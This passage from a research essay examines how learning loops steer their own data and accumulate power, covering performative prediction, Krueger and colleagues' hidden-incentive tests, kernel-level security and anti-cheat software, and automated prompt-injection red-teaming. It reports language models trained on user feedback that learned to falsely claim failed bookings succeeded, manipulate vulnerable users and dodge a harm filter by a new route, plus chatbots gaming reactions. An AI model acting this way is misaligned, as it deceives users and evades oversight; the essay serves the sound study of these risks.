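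Suppose a bank predicts that its customers will each spend θ thousand dollars a month on their cards, and rewards those who reach that amount. A higher prediction comes with a larger reward, so customers spend more. Their spending also varies less, because more of them aim for the target. Let spending have mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 1 − 0.2θ, and let the loss be the squared error. If the bank has deployed φ and is considering θ, the expected loss on its present data is

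(1 − 0.2φ) + (1 + 0.5φ − θ)².

The first term is variation that no single prediction can remove. The second is the squared gap between the prediction and average spending. Retraining can change only the second term, so it always sets the prediction to the current average, 1 + 0.5φ. Starting from 0, the prediction moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and it settles at 2, where the loss is 0.60.

Once the bank deploys θ, customers respond to θ instead of φ, and the loss becomes

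PR(θ) = (1 − 0.2θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)².

The loss is lowest at θ = 2.4, where it is 0.56. Customers then spend 2.2 on average, so the optimal model overestimates by 0.2. The bank's loss is still lower overall because the variance has fallen from 0.60 to 0.52, which more than offsets the 0.04 that the overestimate adds.

| Prediction | Loss on data from the stable model | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
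| 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 2.6 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

An engineer who tests candidates on stored data sees only the middle column and rejects 2.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never count against the model. They distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting current data better, and steering means moving people towards data that are easier to fit. Going from 2 to 2.4 raises the loss on current data by 0.16, but steering lowers the loss by 0.20. They use the term performative power for how far a platform can steer people in this way.

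### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. Its slope must also change gradually, by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. Finally, the data must not react too sharply to the model:

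W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the card example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If spending follows a bell curve and predictions stay between 0 and 4, ε is at most about 0.55.

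Without any one of these assumptions, retraining can fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says such jumps in the outcome are common when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. A bank that blocks payments above a certain score does this. The basic theory also assumes that redeploying an old model would bring back its old data, but fraudsters don't forget what they have learned.

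If the loss also changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. So when a model has little influence on its data, steering that data can reduce the loss only slightly.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the influence is strong. Suppose the average outcome for case x is s(x) + b·f(x), where f(x) is the prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is a stable signal that the model cannot affect. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

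fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b·fₜ(x)) / (1 + δ).

Retraining converges to s(x) / (1 + δ − b) if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ. In the card example, s is 1 and b is 0.5. If b were 1.5, the predictions without a penalty would be 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and would keep growing. With a penalty of 3, the prediction would settle at 0.4, but customers would then spend 1.6 on average. The penalised model's predictions are on the wrong scale by a wide margin, but they still rank cases by the stable signal if b is the same for every case. If b varies, the ranking can be distorted too.

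Under the same theory, a bank's auditors could in principle estimate its model's influence from three successive versions. In the card example, the first three predictions are 0, 1 and 1.5. The second step is half the size of the first, and that ratio, 0.5, is the feedback strength b. Hardt warns that the calculation fails if the environment is also changing for other reasons, as it nearly always is in fraud.

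All these results describe a procedure that reacts to its own influence but is not designed to use it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimum, but often accepts a stable point because it is easier to find and verify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review methods for finding the optimum. Some make small changes to the deployed model and keep those that lower the resulting loss. Others explore more widely, because performative risk can have several separate low points. Both kinds have to deploy models to learn anything, since nobody can observe D(θ) until θ is in use.

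An outer loop does roughly this when it compares versions by their live results. If the bank tries 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 on four similar groups of customers, each large enough to show small differences, it will keep 2.4, even if nobody knows that this version works by making customers more predictable.

An outer loop can easily select for steering in the card example because steering improves results immediately. Often, steering makes results worse before it improves them. For example, a fraud model might block so many unusual but honest payments that customers with irregular habits leave the bank. The model would become more accurate once they left, but its results would look worse until then. Whether the outer loop favours this model depends on its selection horizon, the number of rounds of results it counts when choosing which models survive.

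### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied self-caused distribution shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Such a shift can be the system's purpose, as when a good collision alarm changes how people drive and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

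They separate three meanings of "incentive". An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system carries out the behaviour. At the bank, an incentive to drive away irregular customers is present whenever their payments are harder to score. Daily retraining on past payments hides it, because the training algorithm gets no information about which customers a model will drive away. An outer loop that compared models over a year might reveal it, but might still not pursue it if the yearly figures were too noisy.

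This is a weaker claim than pursuit of power, because a system can pursue an incentive without ever finding a way round a blockage.

Hiding an incentive is also different from forbidding the behaviour it encourages. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds for good reasons.

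### Two unit tests

A learner in a complicated system could fail to pursue an incentive for many reasons. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two very simple environments in which a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This raises the squared error by at least 0.25 now but lowers it later. A learner fails the test if it predicts more than 0.5 for that number.

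The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that keeps defecting gets −½ a round, while one that keeps cooperating gets 0. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so cooperation counts as failure here. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

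Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can select behaviour directly. With this outer loop and a large population, learners often failed both tests, even though their measure of success had not changed.

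Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections in the outer loop made failure more common. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations were more likely to contain a few learners that happened to cooperate a great deal, and selection then spread them. Shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to act.

Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step, which is surprising because one might expect frequent selection to favour quick rewards. To see how, suppose that one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It earns ½ in that round, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy also earns ½, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original gets −½. A round later, both defectors get −½ while the remaining cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop starts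 replacing the defectors.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first was a longer selection horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was more than 1. The second was a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

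One experiment isolated the correlation by using Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, with no outer loop. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate, except that it chose at random 10% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its defections followed defection and most of its cooperation followed cooperation. This brought the two averages closer together, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This result required starting the agent with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

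A short selection horizon alone doesn't stop a bank from rewarding fraud models that steer outcomes. If the bank judges each regional model on this month's losses, but last month's version influenced which customers and fraudsters are still active in the region, the bank is still rewarding steering.

### A recommender that narrows its audience

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic. The more the top article interested users, the more likely they became to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In one condition, 20 recommenders learned side by side. In the other, population-based training also selected among them for accuracy every ten steps.

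Self-caused shift was bound to happen here because the researchers had built it into the simulated users. They tested whether the outer loop would increase it. Across 20 matched trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

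Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection produced more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it produced less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds elsewhere, a loop might look harmless in early trials and begin to steer users as its models improve. But one toy environment cannot show that 60%, or any other fixed level, matters for real services. The results also depended on the mix of users being fairly even at the start and changing faster than individual interests.

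### Moving learners between environments

The same researchers tested a remedy called context swapping. They placed several learners in separate copies of an environment and moved each to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperated then passed the benefit to the next occupant, whose score rose relative to its own. Cooperating therefore gave a learner no advantage in selection. For full protection, there should be more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

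In both unit tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The main exception was with 10 learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in the recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how far or how fast users changed. Without that training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of it grow different from one another. If one copy fills with sports readers and another with politics readers, the best recommendation differs between them, and a learner swapped in from another copy does badly for reasons unrelated to steering users.

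A bank that rotated fraud models between regions would probably face this problem. It would probably also violate the method's assumption that copies don't influence each other, because fraudsters blocked in one region can move to the next.

### Language models trained on their users' approval

In the experiments so far, steering mostly needed an outer loop because the inner loop learned only from the current prediction or reward. But when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions, the user's response to each answer is the reward, so the chatbot can learn through ordinary training that influencing the user increases its reward.

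In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on conversations marked with a thumbs up or down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool returned an error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In that case the model was changing what users did to improve later feedback, over a horizon of only two turns.

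The researchers also tested conversations resembling therapy, in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement and the model had background information on each user. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to this vulnerable minority and treated nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

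Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even at 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking case, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to catch. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study of similar environments, found that safety training could reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment was designed.

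The booking result has the form of pursuing a goal, since training produced another way to avoid bad ratings after the filter blocked the first. The goal was approval, and only one route was blocked. It is harder to say whether planning was involved. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it sometimes described manipulating users, nearly always as being for their own good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

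These experiments used no real users, and the researchers call the feedback in the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. They also tried rewarding results over as many as ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but found no significant increase, which they attribute to unstable training. So far, the 2020 unit tests support the idea that longer horizons make manipulation worse, but these experiments on language models do not.

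*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that was tested on real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight their training gave to that prediction, and compared them in live use with at least a million prompts each.

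| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbots learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

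Han and colleagues also checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in reactions after release. The researchers recommend using the reward model to decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This would make the proxy part of the outer loop as well, and release decisions could then select for pleasing users even if no engineer trained a model on the proxy directly.

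Another production team became more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation tracked the team's main measure of quality well but were unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it when the chatbot flattered them at the end of a conversation. The team linked this bias to the flattery seen earlier in ChatGPT. After a failed experiment, the team used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers used in training. This weakens the pressure to please users, but the ranking still passes some of it on to the next model.

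### Rewards that nobody wrote down

A loop can also train on approval without any explicit reward. People keep and share the AI outputs they like, and developers later train new models on web text that includes them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that training only on outputs that passed some filter is a special case of reinforcement learning. Passing the filter counts as a reward of 1 and being discarded counts as 0, so discarded outputs contribute nothing to the update.

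They tested the idea on planning puzzles, using a program that stood in for users by keeping only correct solutions. Over five generations, a small language model came to solve 196% more block-stacking tasks, 401% more planetary-rover tasks and 196% more box-pushing tasks. It also found much longer plans than the original model had. They warn that when real users do the filtering, the hidden reward may conflict with a model's safety training.

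Fraud investigators filter in a similar way when they decide which cases are clear enough to add to the training set. If they favour cases that are quick to close, the loop partly trains for quick closure. But the reward in this proof applies to one output at a time. It would favour outputs that gradually change the investigators' standards only if those outputs were also more likely to pass the current filter, or if an outer loop compared models over a longer period.

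Competition adds another outer loop, because users choose between models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training language models to win simulated contests for customers, voters and social media audiences made them more persuasive and also more deceptive. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models a cycle in which people with different politics choose different models, and each model then adapts to feedback from its own audience. This cycle resembles the 2020 recommender, in which the mix of users changed along with the system. One intervention in the 2026 study gives every model the average feedback of all users, which breaks the link between the audience a model attracts and the training it receives. Context swapping tries to break the same link by moving the learners instead.

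A chatbot's flattery is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless someone has compared the chatbot with the same model before the loop started, as Williams and colleagues and Han and colleagues both did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which training on human preferences can increase a model's tendency to agree with users, but describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured this tendency at successive stages of training in several open models. Much of it was present before preference training began, and on most tests preference training often added little or nothing. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets came from an earlier stage, in which developers train the model on example answers.

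### From influence over data to resources

The strongest link between these experiments and power is the second unit test, in which an agent that cooperates gives up half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. A bank makes a similar investment when it pays for a data feed this quarter that reduces fraud in the next. An outer loop that can discover the first investment could presumably discover the second.

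Influence over data is so far only an analogy for gathering power. None of these experiments offered a learner a larger budget, more computing power, access to new systems or protection from being switched off. Systems that gained influence used it in whatever way raised the score, which sometimes left them with less of something a power seeker would want. The simulated recommender ended up with a narrower audience, and Meta's most heavily trained chatbot ended conversations early, which probably left it with less text to learn from. We therefore can't infer a general drive for resources from a system's influence over its data.

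A modified unit test could examine the connection directly. Researchers could let each learner rent one of several extra data sources that bring a benefit later, and vary the rent. If the outer loop selected for renting only when the benefit exceeded the rent, that would support the Price equation's account of accumulation. Researchers could then remove whichever source the learners had come to use, several times over. Learners that kept finding substitutes would be pursuing data, and a second version with computing power for rent would test whether the tendency extended beyond data.

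## What do loops that fight opponents acquire in practice?

Working security services provide rougher evidence than an experiment because nobody controlled the conditions while they grew. But they have been through many more rounds against opponents, and the companies behind them have published a fair amount about what opponents did, what access the defenders took in response and who agreed to it.

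### Antivirus software in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, the program that controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary applications run outside it, in user mode, and depend on it for almost everything they do. Code inside the kernel, usually a driver, can read and change nearly anything on the machine, and a serious fault in it can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that protects organisations' computers against malware. Its adaptation loop is much like the bank's. A sensor on each computer records activity, CrowdStrike's staff and models learn from the records, and customers receive improved detection. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why part of the sensor runs in the kernel. From there, it can observe programs starting and files changing across the system, and block malicious activity. It can also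 load early in start-up, which lets it catch malware that runs before any user-mode program.

Microsoft approved this access and required part of it. CrowdStrike puts every new version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification programme. Sophos, another vendor, has five kernel drivers: two intercept file and process activity, two intercept network activity, and one loads early in start-up. Windows requires the early driver from any vendor that wants to register its product as antivirus software and turn off Microsoft's own. Counting drivers would therefore overstate what the loop accumulated, because one of them exists to meet Microsoft's rules.

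CrowdStrike also sends out small files of detection rules to respond to new attacks between versions of the sensor. The sensor's existing code reads these files, which the company classes as configuration data, not code. Certification tests use the files current at the time, so later files can reach customers without a new certification.

CrowdStrike released one of these files on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file used a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 inputs. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field. The new file looked for a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Techzine's *Microsoft set to withdraw kernel access from security software* reports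 more than 8.5 million affected machines.

CrowdStrike acquired the ability to crash millions of computers at once, though nobody there had any use for it. The ability came from combining its sensor's kernel access with a fast update channel and a large number of customers, each of which made sense by itself. The case is good evidence that power accumulated, and a list of the sensor's permissions would not have shown how much.

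The outage also made kernel access harder to defend, much like the charge for access in the Price equation example. CrowdStrike began to release rule files in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. Techzine reports that Microsoft no longer wanted security software to run in the kernel and was designing a replacement with CrowdStrike and several of its competitors. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* (2025) adds that Microsoft required partner vendors to follow safe procedures for releasing updates. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* describes a private preview, planned for July 2025, that would let selected vendors build products that run in user mode like ordinary applications.

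This withdraws vendors' access, but perhaps only part of it. If Windows gives them the same information by another route, they will still be able to watch the machine but will no longer be able to crash it. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that much work remained before Windows could support a robust security product with no kernel driver. Dozens of vendors have since advised Microsoft on the new design, so they could have asked for a replacement for whatever they were about to lose. Asking would fit the definition of pursuit, although it would also be an ordinary negotiation between companies.

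### Anti-cheat software follows the cheats

Riot Games protects its online games League of Legends and Valorant with an anti-cheat program called Vanguard. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, Riot's anti-cheat lead, Koskinas, explains how cheats moved deeper into players' computers and how Riot responded.

| What cheaters did | What Riot added |
|---|---|
| Changed the running game from user mode | Servers that reject impossible actions, and checks for tampering |
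| Loaded cheats into the kernel, where they can deceive any user-mode program | A kernel driver |
| Used a flawed driver to get in before the game started, then removed the evidence | A driver that starts with Windows and looks for known flawed drivers |
| Took control before Windows had loaded | For Valorant on Windows 11, compulsory Secure Boot, which verifies the software that starts Windows |
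| Copied the game's memory to a second computer through an add-in card | For some accounts, compulsory hardware limits on what such cards can read |
| Returned after a ban | For some accounts, a compulsory security chip with an identity that Riot can ban |

Almost all commercial anti-cheat products used the kernel, as did antivirus software, according to secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020). Riot's Vanguard was unusual because it started with the computer and kept running. Paul Chamberlain of Riot told Engadget that only an always-running component can verify other always-running components. A critic in the same article replied that cheats in the kernel could still change a game's memory without the driver noticing. If so, entering the kernel gave Riot no lasting advantage, which helps explain why it kept adding requirements.

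The approval came from several sources. In *A message about Vanguard from our security & privacy teams*, Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020) say that internal and outside experts reviewed the software, that Microsoft signed Riot's certificate for the driver, and that the driver itself sends no information to Riot. Players could uninstall Vanguard at any time, but Valorant would not run without it, so they had to consent to it to play.

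The extra access worked, according to Riot's own figures. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, reported in 2024 that Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts since bringing Vanguard to League of Legends. Play by automated accounts fell from over a million hours a day to under 5,000. Cheats that play part of the game for their users appeared in about one ranked match in 200. In 2026, Koskinas put the share of ranked matches with any kind of cheater at about 0.7% across both games. The two rates cover different games and cheats, so we can't tell from them whether cheating has risen or fallen since 2024.

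The 2024 post also explains why Vanguard posed less risk of an outage like CrowdStrike's. Vanguard's driver has no network connection and stores no downloaded settings for its next start. If one start fails, the driver doesn't run again until the player updates it. Two services with similar access to the kernel can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they could cause, depending on how quickly and directly their loops can change what runs there.

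In June 2026, Riot gave up some of its access. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) reports that players with a recent version of Windows 11 and certain hardware protections could choose to run Vanguard's driver only while playing. About 35% of players already met the conditions, and about 3% had incompatible hardware. This became possible because Windows had begun to keep a tamper-resistant record of every driver loaded since start-up. Vanguard can read this record when a game begins, so it no longer needs to run from start-up.

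Riot therefore stopped watching continuously but still gets the information it had been watching for. After several different obstacles, it has regained the same kind of power, the ability to check the state of a player's computer, by a different route. Of the real services considered here, Vanguard comes closest to pursuit. But the obstacles came from cheaters, whom Riot openly set out to defeat. The evidence would be stronger if Riot's own privacy staff had refused a kind of access and an equivalent had appeared anyway.

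### Pooled data on fraud and spam

Fraudsters can take stolen card details from one bank to the next, and spammers can send the same message through many email providers. A defender that sees only its own customers discovers each campaign late, so it has a reason to pool data with others. FICO's advice that banks combine their records with outside sources follows this reasoning.

The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, describes processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. A European bank that wants more data for its fraud service therefore has a legal argument for getting it, though it still has to show that the data are necessary.

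Pooling can also happen inside one company. CrowdStrike updates its detection models partly with records that its sensors collect from many customers' computers, so an attack on one customer can improve protection for others. Each new customer brings data as well as revenue, and the data may help attract the next customer. This resembles Drexler's tropism for resources, since the pool of data can grow without anyone planning its size.

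Pooled data may be harder to withdraw than a driver. A company can uninstall a driver in an afternoon, but deleting a data feed doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. An auditor would have to ask for retraining without the feed and check whether a substitute had replaced it.

The evidence is weaker here than for kernel access. FICO's advice and CrowdStrike's records are consistent with accumulation, but they do not show how much data the services gained for each payment or computer they protected. They also give no evidence of pursuit, which would require a case where someone cut off a source of data and the defender replaced it.

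### Programs that fight for one computer

Experiments can separate a loop's tendencies from its managers' choices. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. All warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses. A warrior can crash its opponents by overwriting their instructions, and it can start extra threads, each running from its own point in memory.

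The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and changed the warriors. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that did well against the winners of earlier rounds, then added the new winner to the list of opponents. Within a round, it kept the best warrior it found for each combination of thread count and memory use. This preserved variety, which made the search much more effective.

The scoring rule is important for any claim about power. With N warriors and a battle of T steps, warrior i scores

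Fitnessᵢ = Σₜ (N/T) × Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t),

where A is 1 while a warrior is running and 0 once it has stopped. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The rule directly rewards staying in operation and removing rivals, so the experiment can't show that self-preservation emerges without a reward for it. However, the rule gives no points for holding memory or running threads.

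The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human-written programs, but a single specialist did so against only 27.9% on average. The researchers then ran the loop for many rounds from 96 different starting programs. The winners became better against human-written programs they had never faced, and one of them defeated about 80%. Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

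The best warriors had many threads and covered little memory. Extra threads don't give a warrior more computing time, because each warrior executes one instruction per step however many threads it has. They make it harder to kill, since an opponent has to stop every thread. Selection in this game therefore favoured one useful resource, threads, over another, memory, which counts against the idea that opponents push a loop to gather resources of every kind.

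Among warriors with few threads, those that covered more memory did better. This looks a little like substitution, where one means of survival replaces another that is scarce. But Kumar and colleagues caution that the comparison averages scores earned against different opponents, and nobody had taken threads away from a loop that relied on them. To test for pursuit, researchers could cap the number of threads after several rounds, see whether later winners spread through memory instead, and then limit memory as well.

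### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

In an older experiment, players gained control of objects without being rewarded for it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Each hider gained 1 point at every moment when all the hiders were out of sight, and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

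At first, the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further stages, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every spare box before building their shelter.

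By the end, the hiders were trying to control every movable object, although the scoring didn't reward them for it. The rules made this control possible because only the team that locked an object could unlock it, so a lock kept the object from the other side for the rest of the game. Without that rule, locking would have been much less useful. Acquiring objects also didn't guarantee success, because teams with one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking everything.

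When the hiders blocked one way into the shelter, the seekers pursued their goal by finding another. That goal was to see the hiders, which the score rewarded directly. The hiders' growing control of boxes and ramps is a better parallel to an instrumental goal, since it helped them only by keeping them out of sight. Both teams had opponents but no overseers, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a loop would do if a manager refused it a tool.

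### Training attackers to protect AI agents

Some current loops use one AI model to attack another. They are often meant to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that protects an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. An attacking model proposes an attack, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent and revises it. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The loop can also include methods seen in real attacks.

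OpenAI let its attacking model read the agent's full reasoning, which it lets no outsider do. It gave the model this access to stay ahead of real attackers, who adapt. The access stayed inside the company, which both requested and approved it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version in which an attacker trains against a varied group of defending models that learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models, and more than any other safety training a developer has documented.

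The researchers made most of the data from ordinary training tasks by letting the attacker alter something the defender would read. As OpenAI adds tasks to make its products more capable, the loop can turn those tasks into new material for attacks. It can therefore accumulate data without anyone requesting a new source for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the trained attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in one test against an older model, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6, then the new model, failed against only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 did less well on kinds of attack and tasks it had not trained on, where its success rate at resisting ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The remaining failures give OpenAI a reason to run another round, and it says it will keep increasing both computing and data.

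The loop also penalizes the attacker for taking too much access. The attacker may usually change only one piece of material that a real outsider could plausibly control. If it breaks this limit or others set for the task, it gets no reward. Wallace and colleagues say such limits are necessary because a model in training has many ways to cheat by changing things a real attacker could not reach. Ordinary software and language models together check each attack, and the researchers judged by inspection that the checks were highly effective.

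These checks would be a good place to look for pursuit and planning. The attacker already learns to exploit the weaknesses of particular defenders, as OpenAI trained it to do. Learning to exploit weaknesses in the checks would be more worrying. Researchers could record rejected attacks throughout training, close off each method of cheating as it appeared, and see whether the attacker found others. Without such a record, the published results are evidence only that the loop accumulates data and computing, which OpenAI's stated intentions are enough to explain.

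### Did people simply choose the access?

The simplest rival explanation is that engineers saw a threat, asked for the access they needed to deal with it and persuaded someone to approve it. The public statements fit this well. Riot's developers even expected to give up some access. In *Microsoft may force Riot to kill Vanguard in LoL, Valorant*, Hernandez quotes their August 2024 prediction that Windows would one day protect its own kernel well enough for Vanguard to start with the game. That happened less than two years later.

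The rival explanation is weaker if it means that the outcome depended on particular people. Makers of anti-cheat and antivirus software have different staff, customers and histories, yet most of them put drivers in the kernel. Riot would probably have done so under another head of anti-cheat. We would expect this pattern under Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. But competent engineers who face the same problem often find the same solution, and in a loop run by people, the pressure works largely through their judgement. We therefore can't tell from the similarity alone whether it came from the loop's pressure or from good individual judgement.

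CrowdStrike's engineers had good reasons for using the kernel and for sending out rules quickly, but the company introduced staged release for the rule files only after one of those files had caused the crash. People planned each step, but nobody seems to have decided how much power the steps would add up to. All of these cases can be explained without assuming a loop that models its overseers and works around them.

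The choice of cases probably exaggerates the tendency. Kernel drivers attract attention because they are intrusive, and outages produce detailed reports. People have little reason to write about a service that has done its job for ten years with the same data and permissions. To estimate how common accumulation is, researchers would need to follow a sample of services from the start, including those whose requests for access were refused.

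Microsoft's plan to move security products out of the kernel could provide a better test of pursuit. Researchers could list what each vendor's driver could observe and block before the move, then check which abilities returned, how, and at whose request. If an ability returned because Microsoft had designed a safer replacement, that would be enough to explain it. If several vendors separately recovered an ability that Microsoft had meant to remove, Microsoft's planning would be a much harder explanation to support. The vendors' internal records could show whether anyone had set out to recover it.

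## Can a loop become hard to switch off without anyone intending it?

Vanguard had deep access to players' computers, but they could uninstall it whenever they liked, so deep access doesn't by itself make a service hard to remove. Even if its model doesn't try to stay on, a service can become hard to remove when protection built against opponents also hinders its owners, when customers and other systems come to depend on it, or when people grow fond of it and defend it.

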